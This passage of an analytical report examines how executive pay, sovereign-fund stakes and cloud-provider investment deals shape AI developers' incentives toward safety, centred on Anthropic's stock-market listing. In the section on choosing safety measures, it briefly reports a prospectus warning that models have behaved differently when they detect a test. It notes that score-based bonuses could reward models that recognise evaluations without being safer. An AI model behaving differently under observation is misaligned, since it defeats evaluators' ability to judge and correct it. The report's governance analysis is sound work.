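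Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita are much more sceptical. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), they reviewed the disclosures of S&P 100 companies and found that just over half used ESG measures in their chief executive's pay. Most of these measures covered a narrow part of what the company does to staff, customers or the environment, so Bebchuk and Tallarita expect the multitask problem to appear. They also found that most companies disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether an executive had earned the money. Companies can then use vague targets to raise executives' pay at shareholders' expense without making the public safer.

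The more favourable findings may still hold for some of a developer's work. Each year, a developer can measure the share of its staff who use secure login devices, just as a company can measure its emissions. But emissions data cannot be used to judge whether a bonus can reduce a risk that may not appear for decades.

### What AI developers disclose

Of the large companies that build or fund frontier AI, Microsoft has the clearest link between pay and a kind of safety, but the link covers computer security in general, with no separate score for dangerous model behaviour. The following year, Nadella's pay fell about 6% to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reports that weaker revenue from Xbox, the company's games business, reduced his cash bonus.

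Anthropic paid its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $18 million for 2025 and its president, Daniela Amodei, $16.4 million, mostly in shares and options. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board tied some of their new share awards to the company's stock-market listing. Published accounts of the prospectus mention no safety condition on any of the new awards.

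Another difficulty is deciding who would score a safety bonus at Anthropic. The prospectus describes Anthropic as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which allow such companies to operate without a fully independent pay committee. The directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could score the bonus instead, since the trustees have no financial interest in the company.

The large share awards that Sundar Pichai received from Alphabet in 2019 and 2022 depended on his staying and on how Alphabet's returns compared with those of other big companies. Stanciuc gives his reported pay for 2025 as $10.9 million, most of it for personal security. By a different measure, which includes changes in the value of unvested shares, his pay was $213.9 million. A 10% weight for safety in an annual bonus would be tiny compared with such changes.

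Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has for years taken a $1 salary and no bonus or new shares, so he has no incentive pay that the company could tie to safety measures. Courtney Yu, of the pay-data firm Equilar, told Reuters that founders can "just live off the wealth of the equity they already own". At founder-led developers, a safety bonus is therefore more useful for executives just below the founders, such as those in charge of security, computing and product releases.

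### Choosing measures for an AI developer

Evaluation scores and incident counts are the easiest safety measures to find, but probably the worst to tie to pay. In *Berkeley Law professor*, Gadinis (2026) notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test. A team with a bonus for good scores could therefore produce a model that is better at recognising tests but no safer in use. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models. An executive with a bonus for few incidents would gain by leaving those gaps open.

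Measures of conduct avoid some of these problems, because a board can observe conduct even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

| Measure | How executives could game it | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits passed | Choose a lenient auditor or a narrow scope | Independent directors choose the auditor and the scope |
| Incidents reported on time | Look for fewer incidents, or define them narrowly | Auditors plant test incidents |
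| Commitments kept | Make vague promises, or weaken them before a release | Judge each release by the promises in force when work on it began |

An audit can check whether a developer protects its models from theft as well as it has promised. A pass or fail reveals little, so the board could score the company on how many serious findings it fixed within 90 days. Auditors also need access to more than the official record, as the Massey case shows. Gadinis notes that in corporate scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew about the problems long before outsiders did. The outside evaluators whom Mowshowitz expects to work inside Anthropic would be well placed to compare its records with what happened. A stock exchange could require outside examinations as a condition of listing, but a board can write them into a pay plan without waiting for such a rule.

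Tying pay to the share of incidents reported on time requires a safeguard against executives who avoid finding problems. A developer that finds 40 incidents and reports 38 on time scores 95%, while one that barely looks, finds two and reports both on time scores 100%. Auditors could secretly stage 20 harmless incidents a year, such as a fake attempt to copy a model, and score the company on the share it detects and reports. If it reports 12, its score is 60%, however few real incidents it has found.

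Whether a company keeps its safety commitments is the measure most closely tied to its most important decisions. Gadinis quotes a letter in which Anthropic's founders describe holding back their most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Under a plan like Microsoft's, losing such revenue would reduce executives' pay, and a bonus for keeping commitments would partly offset the reduction. The board would need to include commitments that cost money, because executives could otherwise earn the bonus by keeping a long list of easy ones.

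### How much money to put at stake

A board can estimate the necessary penalty from what an executive would gain by breaking a commitment:

**Penalty > gain from the breach ÷ chance of discovery**

Suppose releasing a model before its safety tests are finished would raise the share price by 2%, and auditors discover half of such releases. An executive with $9 million in shares gains $180,000 from the early release, so the penalty must exceed $360,000 to deter it. If safety measures determine 10% of a $2 million annual bonus, the executive risks losing only $200,000, or $400,000 if they would otherwise have earned the maximum score, which doubles the payout. Cancelling a tenth of the shares would cost the executive $900,000.

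The gain on an executive's other shares outweighs the penalty here too, as it does when the executive decides whether to report an incident. To deter an early release, the penalty has to exceed about $4.4 million for an executive with another $100 million of stock, and $800 million for a founder with $20 billion. The board would do better to give the decision on early releases to people who don't gain from a higher share price.

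## Choosing sovereign funds and other investors with long mandates

Pay rules have little effect on a founder with a large shareholding, but founders also choose their company's investors. An investor that can hold shares for twenty years may still own them when a safety measure produces its benefits in year eight.

### What makes an investor able to wait

Venture funds usually run for about ten years, sometimes with a short extension, and then must return the money to their backers. A fund in its fifth year that buys into a developer has about five years left. If the developer has gone public by the end of the fund's term, the fund can give its backers the shares instead of selling them, but the backers may sell at once. Sovereign wealth funds and university endowments normally have no end date.

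Venture managers also tend to advertise a yearly rate of return, which makes delay look expensive. An investment that triples in four years returns 32% a year, and one that triples in five returns 25%. A safety review that delayed the sale from the fourth year to the fifth would therefore cut the reported return by seven percentage points, even though the profit was the same. A fund whose goal is total wealth in twenty years would lose only what the money could have earned elsewhere in that year.

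A fund with no end date isn't much more patient if its owner can take the money out at any time. For example, a $100 billion sovereign fund might hold $20 billion in cash and bonds. If oil prices collapse and its government withdraws $30 billion, the fund has to sell $10 billion of other holdings, probably at low prices. An endowment faces the same problem when its university relies on it to pay salaries.

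A patient investor also has to tolerate paper losses, which become more visible once a developer lists. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, held roughly 180 million Anthropic shares, worth about $15 billion at the offer price of $83. On the second day of trading, the price fell from $97.17 to $88.91, and GIC's stake fell in value by about $1.5 billion.

Whether the fund's staff can ignore such a loss depends on how the fund pays them. If bonuses depend on one year's return, a 40% fall counts in full. If they depend on the average over five years, the same fall lowers the average by eight points, and later gains can make up for it. (Funds that invest through hired managers have to solve this problem in the managers' contracts too.)

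A single success can put pressure on a fund with an end date. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the venture firm Notable Capital put roughly 10% of the US part of one fund into Anthropic in March 2025, which perplexed many of its backers. The stake has since grown about fifteenfold on paper, so it would be worth about one and a half times everything the backers put into that part of the fund. They could reasonably want some of the gain in cash.

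Venture firms have not rushed to sell their Anthropic shares, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. This is weak evidence of patience, because lock-ups still prevent most early holders from selling.

### Which states own stakes in AI developers

State-backed investors own parts of at least three frontier developers. The best-documented holding is GIC's in Anthropic, where it has invested more than $4.5 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) named Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, among the significant investors in its May round, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that the Qatar Investment Authority also invested. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) shows that MGX, a technology investor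 that Abu Dhabi set up, has backed three competing developers.

| Investor | Developer | Known investments |
|---|---|---|
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joined the $13 billion round of September 2025; co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026 and the $65 billion round of May 2026 |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joined the May 2026 round |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | Invested again in the May 2026 round |
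| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Co-led the February 2026 round, joined the May round and bought more in the public offering |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round; also invested in xAI's parent, SpaceX, after it went public |

MGX told Bloomberg that its Anthropic stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day's trading. Unlike a typical sovereign fund, MGX has raised money from investors, taking in $49 billion for its first fund, $4 billion more than its target. If that fund has a fixed life, as private funds usually do, some of MGX's money may be no more patient than a venture firm's.

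These stakes carry little formal power at Anthropic. The company has about 7.73 billion Class A shares, according to MarketWatch. If all of GIC's shares are Class A, it holds about 2.3% of that class and 1.2% of the general vote. The founders' single share outweighs every other holder in that vote. Neither GIC's announcement of the February round nor Anthropic's announcement of the May round mentions a board seat or a veto for a sovereign fund.

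KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* reports that Spark Capital, a venture firm, gained representation on Anthropic's board after leading a round in May 2023. The whole round raised $450 million, a tenth of what GIC later invested. An investor can gain more influence by investing early, when the company has few alternatives, than by investing far more later.

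US law gives foreign states another reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review even a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets.

Investors without votes can still have influence. A 2024 forum post, *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, asked whether AI developers had largely freed themselves from their investors. One reader replied that informal power matters more than formal power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no formal control but could credibly offer to hire the staff. OpenAI also had to consider how potential investors would view its conduct.

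A sovereign fund can refuse to join a developer's next funding round, though it can't easily hire away the developer's researchers. That refusal matters less when the developer has plenty of cash. Zinner reports that the listing and private sale added about $117 billion after costs to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic already had. GIC's $4.5 billion is less than 2% of the combined sum, so Anthropic could do without any one such fund today. It might need them more in a few years, when more of its $900 billion of commitments comes due.

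### Whether patient shareholders change companies

In *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (1998), the accounting scholar Brian Bushee studied companies with a temptation to cut research. Their profits before research costs had fallen, but by little enough that a cut could hide the fall. For example, a company might earn $100 million before research costs one year and spend $40 million on research, leaving a profit of $60 million. If it earns $90 million the next year, it can still report $60 million by cutting research to $30 million.

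In Bushee's 1998 study, managers were generally less likely to cut research and development to avoid reporting lower earnings when institutions, such as pension and mutual funds, owned more of the company's shares. They were more likely to do so when much of the stock belonged to what Bushee called transient institutions, which trade often and buy shares whose price or profits have been rising. The finding is relevant to AI developers because their managers can cut safety work for the same reason. But frequent traders may not cause these cuts, since they may prefer companies whose managers already chase quarterly profits.

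*Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (2013), by Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales, suggests why institutional owners may help companies innovate. US companies with more institutional ownership produced more patents, weighted by citations, and their chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs when profits fell. The economists argue that institutions can tell bad luck from bad management, so executives can attempt risky research without fearing dismissal if it fails.

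Aghion and his co-authors used additions to the S&P 500 to check whether institutions were simply picking inventive companies. Many funds buy a share when it joins the index, whatever they think of the company's research. The link between institutional ownership and innovation remained, although joining the index can change a company in other ways.

At an AI developer, the same job protection could help a chief executive who delays a release and loses sales, or one who takes a dangerous gamble. A shareholder would have to understand the company's safety work to tell the two apart, just as institutions have to understand research to forgive an honest failure.

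*Do Long-Term Investors Improve Corporate Decision Making?* (2018), by Jarrad Harford, Ambrus Kecskés and Sattar Mansi, reports that companies with more long-term investors manipulated their accounts less and committed less fraud. They innovated more, but invested less in several other areas and paid more out to shareholders. Their shares earned higher returns and their risk was lower.

The finding on fraud is probably the most encouraging for safety, since an owner who discourages managers from hiding losses may also discourage them from hiding incidents. But all these studies cover listed companies whose shareholders can vote managers out or hurt them by selling. Long-term investors have less of this power over a founder-controlled developer, and none of the studies measured harm to outsiders.

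### How sovereign funds differ from other patient owners

The record of sovereign funds is less favourable. In *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson found that companies' share prices rose less when sovereign funds bought stakes than when private investors did. Over the next three years, the companies sovereign funds had invested in also had falling returns on assets and slower sales growth.

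The discount was larger when the fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. This suggests that investors feared political interference. If investors had instead worried that sovereign funds were too passive to supervise managers, a board seat should have made the discount smaller.

A lower share price is bad for investors but not necessarily for the public. Slower sales growth could result from taking more care, though the study doesn't show that it did. For a developer, the discount is mainly a warning that giving a state a board seat may lead other investors to pay less for the company's shares.

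In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013), Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar found that funds with politicians involved in their management were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers. The funds with politicians involved also tended to buy into industries whose valuations fell over the following year. Sovereign funds in general seemed to follow trends, investing more at home when domestic share prices were high and more abroad when foreign prices were high.

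One would not expect a patient investor to buy when prices are high. This matters for AI because the three rounds GIC joined valued Anthropic at $183 billion, $380 billion and $965 billion within nine months. Investors who followed the trend have done very well so far, so a developer might find out only in a slump which of its sovereign investors had long-term plans and which were following the market.

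### What the state behind the fund may want

A sovereign fund can spare a developer from relying on investors who need an early sale, and it may keep buying when others stop. GIC (2026) calls its method a "lifecycle investment approach". Chris Emanuel, who runs GIC's technology investments, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's listing was "just one moment in a company's journey" and that GIC would keep its stake afterwards.

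The state that owns the fund may also want things other than returns, such as early access to models, data centres on its territory or goodwill in Washington. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, notes that a delegation from the United Arab Emirates was seeking closer ties with US companies when Anthropic listed. This does not show that MGX has asked Anthropic for favours.

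Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objects to Abu Dhabi's investment in Anthropic whether or not it brings influence. Biddle points out that Anthropic argues democracies must lead in AI, yet an authoritarian monarchy owns part of the company and shares in its profits. Limiting an investor to a small stake without a board seat addresses the worry about control, but not this objection.

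MGX's other investments also affect how it would see a safety delay. MGX and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX also plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the AI company Mistral and the French state bank Bpifrance. A fund with $20 billion in a developer and $30 billion in data centres that rent computers to the industry would lose $500 million if a delay lowered the value of both by 1%. An investor with only the $20 billion stake in the developer would lose $200 million, so the fund would need to expect two and a half times as much benefit before it supported the delay.

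However, MGX's data centre investments also give it more to lose from carelessness, because a disaster that led governments to restrict AI would hurt them too. And since it has stakes in three rival developers, MGX should, like a universal owner, care less about who wins the race, though it could still want all of them to go fast.

A state also has a reason for caution that private investors lack, because it pays for some of the damage when its own people are harmed. The $3 billion measure from earlier made a $5 trillion harm 0.5 percentage points less likely. If 0.5% of that harm would fall on Singapore, the measure saves the country $125 million on average. If Singapore's fund, GIC, owned 1% of the developer, its share of the measure's cost would be only $30 million. But GIC's job is to invest the country's reserves, so its staff have little reason to count public costs such as hospital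 bills unless the government asks them to.

These investors have talked about Anthropic's growth much more than about caution. Faisal reports that GIC waited until Anthropic's finance chief showed Emanuel that better models were winning business customers. GIC has also backed a venture that helps companies deploy Claude. But MGX said its money would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", and Anthropic's announcement of the May round lists safety research among the uses of the funds. Neither statement commits Anthropic to a particular amount.

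### Questions to ask before taking the money

A developer can learn most of what it needs from an investor's documents and past conduct.

1. When must the fund return its money, and who can order an early withdrawal?
2. What did it sell in the last market crash?
3. Over how many years does it measure returns when it sets staff bonuses?
4. Do serving politicians sit on its board or approve its investments?
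5. Which chip, energy, data-centre and rival AI companies does it or its government own?
6. Does the state expect anything besides shares, such as a local data centre or early access to models?
7. Has it ever supported a company that gave up revenue for safety?

Only the last question tests whether a fund cares about safety. A fund could answer the first three very well and still want every model released as soon as possible.

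### Terms that make patience binding

Emanuel's LinkedIn post is a statement of intent, and GIC could change its mind. Anthropic's lock-up binds shareholders, but it ends in stages over about a year. Before it listed, the company considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. None of these arrangements commits investors for anywhere near the eight years that the safety measure in the first section needed to produce a benefit.

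A developer could instead require buyers to keep all the shares it sells them for five years, then let them sell a fifth each year from year six to year ten. The contract should also ban buyers from hedging the shares or borrowing against them, as with executives' shares.

A fund that agrees to a holding period will want a lower price in return. If it pays $5 billion at a 15% discount, it receives shares worth about $5.9 billion, so the holding period costs the other owners roughly $0.9 billion. That is poor value unless having the fund as an investor brings some benefit, such as guaranteed money in a slump.

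The developer could use transfer limits to control who owns the shares next, keeping the right to buy them back first at the market price and barring sales to rivals or certain governments. These limits have to cover the company through which the fund holds its shares, because the fund could otherwise sell that company without formally transferring the shares. State-owned funds can claim immunity from foreign courts, so the contract needs a waiver of that immunity and a named arbitrator.

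Voting rights are the hardest term to settle. Without votes, a patient fund can't push for faster releases, but it can't defend safety spending against impatient shareholders either. Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares partly address this for strategic partners. According to Anthropic's registration statement, they usually become voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer buys them. This arrangement limits the partner's power but doesn't reward it for staying, since it can sell at the full price of a voting share.

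A narrower right might suit a sovereign fund better. The fund could have the power to block any weakening of the developer's written safety commitments, but no say over directors or products. This veto would help it keep the developer cautious without letting it demand faster development. The fund might still agree to weaker commitments in exchange for a data centre, so the contract should require the developer to publish every other agreement it has with the fund or its government. A foreign state's veto could also lead the US government to review the investment, so a developer may prefer to give the veto to a domestic endowment or foundation.

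## Judging stakes held by cloud companies and chipmakers

Cloud providers and chipmakers, like sovereign funds, have no fixed date by which they must sell their shares. But they also sell computing to the developers they partly own, so they can profit from a developer's growth both as shareholders and as suppliers. Anyone judging such a strategic investor has to read the share purchase and the supply contract together.

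### Following one dollar through a deal

In a typical deal, the cloud company buys shares in the developer, which promises to buy computing from it for several years. Suppose the cloud company pays $1 for new shares. The developer spends that dollar on computing that costs the cloud company 60 cents to supply, and new investors later pay twice as much per share.

| Event | What the cloud company books | What the developer books |
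|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | $1 less cash and $1 of shares; no profit | $1 more cash; no revenue |
| Computing | $1 of revenue and 40 cents of profit | $1 of expense |
| New funding round | A $1 gain on its shares, but no cash | No gain or loss |

The cloud company has now reported $1.40 of profit, although it has 60 cents less cash than when it started. If the developer had failed before the new round, the cloud company would have lost 60 cents instead of a dollar.

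Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, called this "circular spending" in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They had obtained internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The documents suggested that several of the companies saw a link between the investments and the cloud contracts, though at least one had said publicly that the two were separate. One cloud company put a large cloud commitment first in its list of reasons for the partnership.

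Convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, make the accounts look stranger. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded a charge of $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 because the notes it owed Amazon became more valuable as Anthropic did. No cash left the company. Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

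Money that Amazon invests in Anthropic and gets back as payment for computing now covers only a small part of Anthropic's spending commitment. When the FTC staff gathered their figures, Amazon had invested $8 billion and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with it, not counting any commitment that came with Amazon's latest investment. By June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion over ten years. Even if all $18 billion went back to Amazon, Anthropic would need at least $92 billion from customers and other investors. The size of the commitment therefore matters more for judging Anthropic's horizon than the circular flow of money does.

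### Current stakes and commitments

Outsiders learned much more about these deals from Anthropic's IPO filing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum payments from the amended filing. OpenAI has published no such filing, but AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) collects the contracts announced by OpenAI's suppliers and others.

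| Investor | Developer | Stake or investment | Computing the developer has promised to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% at the listing | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% at the listing | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | A smaller stake | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025, less since | $250 billion |
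| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion, announced in February 2026 | About $138 billion |

Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the suppliers deliver it. It can end the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, though it can also cancel some Microsoft capacity if that capacity is never delivered. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

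Chipmakers use a wider range of deals. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of quarterly rent. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the interest is normally 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. At that rate, if Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent in notes and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

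Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. In October 2025, the rival chipmaker AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets.

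### What triggers the next instalment

Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion more, in installments of $5 billion. Each installment becomes available when Anthropic meets a milestone for computing capacity, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion through December 2030, less up to $10 billion because it also bought shares alongside the listing. Google's funding depends on conditions in certain computing contracts and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the funding linked to it.

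A revenue target makes it more expensive to hold back a dangerous model. Suppose a developer must earn $60 billion in twelve months to receive a $10 billion instalment from an investor, and is on course for $62 billion. Its tests then reveal a problem with a model, and delaying the model by three months would cost $4 billion in sales. Revenue would fall to $58 billion, so the investor could also defer the $10 billion.

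This pressure on Anthropic is probably weak for now. Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's targets, and after the listing it has far more cash than the instalments would bring. The pressure would be much stronger on a developer with less money, or on Anthropic after a bad year.

None of the conditions Zinner describes concerns safety. Capacity milestones, like those in AMD's share offer, reward a developer for installing chips sooner. Having the chips sooner could speed up dangerous work, although the developer can also run safety tests on them.

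### Influence without votes

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as identical to the public's Class A shares except in voting and conversion. Class N shares carry votes only where required by law. Delaware law generally lets the holders of a class vote on charter changes that would harm that class's rights.

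If Google sold 500 million of these shares to outsiders, they would generally convert to voting Class A shares. That would raise the number of Class A shares from about 7.73 billion to 8.23 billion and reduce the voting weight of each existing one by about 6%. A large sale could also hurt Anthropic's share price, but it wouldn't threaten the founders' fixed majority of the general vote.

Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each investor can waive its cap on its own, so the caps offer Anthropic little protection. Such a waiver may be how Amazon came to hold 14.6%.

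Non-voting shares also make the relationship harder for outsiders to see. Cape Fear Advisors points out that US disclosure rules define a company's main holders by their voting shares. Anthropic's largest suppliers and investors therefore fall outside the prospectus sections on major holders and related-party dealings.

Cloud companies can also influence a developer through sales and loans. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' online marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft could hurt Anthropic by promoting a rival's models there. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic and can recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

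The FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions. At least one could see sensitive data about how its partner's models were selling, and one reviewed weekly revenue trends. The rights the staff described mostly concern products, technology and money, but an investor with that much access could also ask for reports of security incidents and failed safety tests. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a spokesperson promised regular meetings with partners that would cover safety and security.

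Exclusivity can interfere with caution more directly. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A developer might want to release a risky model to a small group of its own customers first, to see how they use it. The contract would need an exception to allow such trials.

Developers have since become less dependent on any one supplier. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI now has contracts with Amazon and about $300 billion in contracts with Oracle. Anthropic buys computing capacity from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. A single investor can no longer easily stop either developer from working, though moving a large model to different chips takes time.

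### Whether this money is patient

The best argument for strategic investors is that they lose more than other shareholders if the developer fails. Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of the imaginary $400 billion developer, a stake worth $60 billion, and earns a profit of $4.4 billion a year from a ten-year computing contract. A disaster that destroyed the developer at the end of year six would cost the cloud company its stake plus four years of profit, or $77.6 billion before discounting. The cloud company should therefore value a safety measure that prevents the disaster about 29% more than a financial investor with the same stake would.

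That advantage shrinks if the cloud company can rent the computers to someone else. In a document that FTC staff quote, one cloud company noted that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money. Satya Nadella said in 2023 that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. An investor in that position can wait, but it has less reason to care whether the developer survives. A disaster that reduced demand for AI everywhere would still hurt it.

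The largest cloud companies can also get through a slump without selling their stakes. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's yearly commitments equal about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue and 4.1% of Alphabet's, compared with 39% of Broadcom's and 63% of SpaceX's, which rents computing to Anthropic through its AI business. A pause that would barely affect Amazon's sales could be a crisis for Broadcom and SpaceX, so a designer shouldn't assume that every supplier is patient.

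Amazon's profits also depend on the value of its stake in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on the stake in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from revaluing its holdings after a new funding round. Amazon bought another $5 billion of shares in April, according to Quartz (2026), and Anthropic's May funding round more than doubled the value of those shares on paper.

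Losses could be just as large. Amazon carried its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September. A 10% fall would be a loss of about $24 billion, more than twice what Anthropic must spend with Amazon in an average year. Amazon's managers might want Anthropic to keep growing quickly so they can avoid reporting such a loss. This pressure is probably moderate, because Amazon reports these gains and losses separately from its operating profit and analysts can ignore them.

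The minimum payments are a bigger problem. They fall on the developer and can make it less patient, even if the same supply contract makes the investor more patient. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon average about $27.5 billion a year, or nearly $7 billion a quarter. If Anthropic paused its largest training run for three months, it would still owe the minimums. It could use the computers to serve customers or test models, or perhaps make up the spending later, but it couldn't save the money by slowing down.

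Anthropic's own customers have given it no matching guarantee, and many can leave with little or no notice. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) quotes the company's warning that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to release models early, regardless of what its shareholders want.

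Strategic investors may also prefer growth for its own sake. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* notes that Amazon agreed to the investment in April, two months after its OpenAI deal. Like Abu Dhabi's MGX, Amazon has little reason to care which rival wins, but it earns more if both use more computing. The April deal also commits Anthropic to several generations of Amazon's Trainium chips, which Amazon says the two companies work together to design.

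### Evidence from corporate venture capital

Large companies have invested in start-ups for decades, usually through in-house units that economists call corporate venture capital. In *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (2014), Thomas Chemmanur, Elena Loutskina and Xuan Tian compared start-ups backed by corporate investors with those backed only by independent venture funds. The start-ups with corporate investors produced more patents, even though they were younger, riskier and less profitable.

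The economists found evidence that corporate investors understood the technology better and were more tolerant of failure. An investor that tolerates a failed experiment might also accept a delayed model, which is useful if the delay is for safety. But patents don't measure safety, and an investor can tolerate technical failure while still demanding speed. Start-ups that were already inventive may also have attracted corporate investors, although the study used matched comparisons and a difference-in-differences test to reduce that problem.

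Corporate investors' patience may not last. Song Ma, a finance economist at Yale, found in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (2020) that companies tend to start venture capital programmes when their own innovation has weakened. They invest in start-ups that know things they don't, use what they learn, and often close the programme within a few years, once their own research has recovered.

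The FTC staff found similar reasoning at one cloud company, which saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Catching up doesn't always end a partnership, since Google has continued to invest in Anthropic while having a leading model of its own, Gemini. Still, a developer should ask what its investor would gain from the stake if the investor had nothing left to learn from the developer.

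Thomas Hellmann's *A Theory of Strategic Venture Investing* (2002) models the conflict of interest. A strategic investor owns an asset that the start-up will make more or less valuable. If the start-up makes it more valuable, the investor has an extra reason to help and will often offer better terms than an independent fund. If the start-up threatens its value, the investor has a reason to hold back support, and the entrepreneur may do better with an independent investor, either alone or leading a group in which the strategic investor stays passive.

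Anthropic fits both cases because it makes Google's data centres more valuable and Gemini less valuable. Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Class N shares keep such an investor passive, as Hellmann advises, but only in shareholder votes. They don't limit a rival's control over computing, sales channels or the next instalment of funding.

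### What competition regulators have found

The FTC staff report warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers and could give cloud companies information that their competitors lack. It did not find that any of the partnerships was illegal. Two commissioners dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). *Cloud and Competition Policy* (Troutman, 2025), a law firm article, called the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain. The report's evidence ends in September 2024, before most of the contracts described above.

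In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since taken outright control. Under merger law, regulators assess whether control has changed hands, so they can clear a partnership without examining whether its terms encourage the developer to rush.

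### Testing a proposed deal

A developer should start by finding out who can cut off its money or computing power, and on what grounds. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI business could cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Zinner reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027. That makes it easier for Anthropic to slow down, but it also lets SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, withdraw the computers. Requiring the supplier to give longer notice than the developer would reduce that risk and keep most of the benefit.

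The trigger for each instalment is harder to check from outside. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's money and the capacity figures tied to Amazon's. A director or large investor who can see those numbers should work out whether a three-month delay would cause the developer to miss them. Investors could remove the pressure to avoid delays by paying on fixed dates, or give the developer a reason to be careful by paying after an outside audit of its security.

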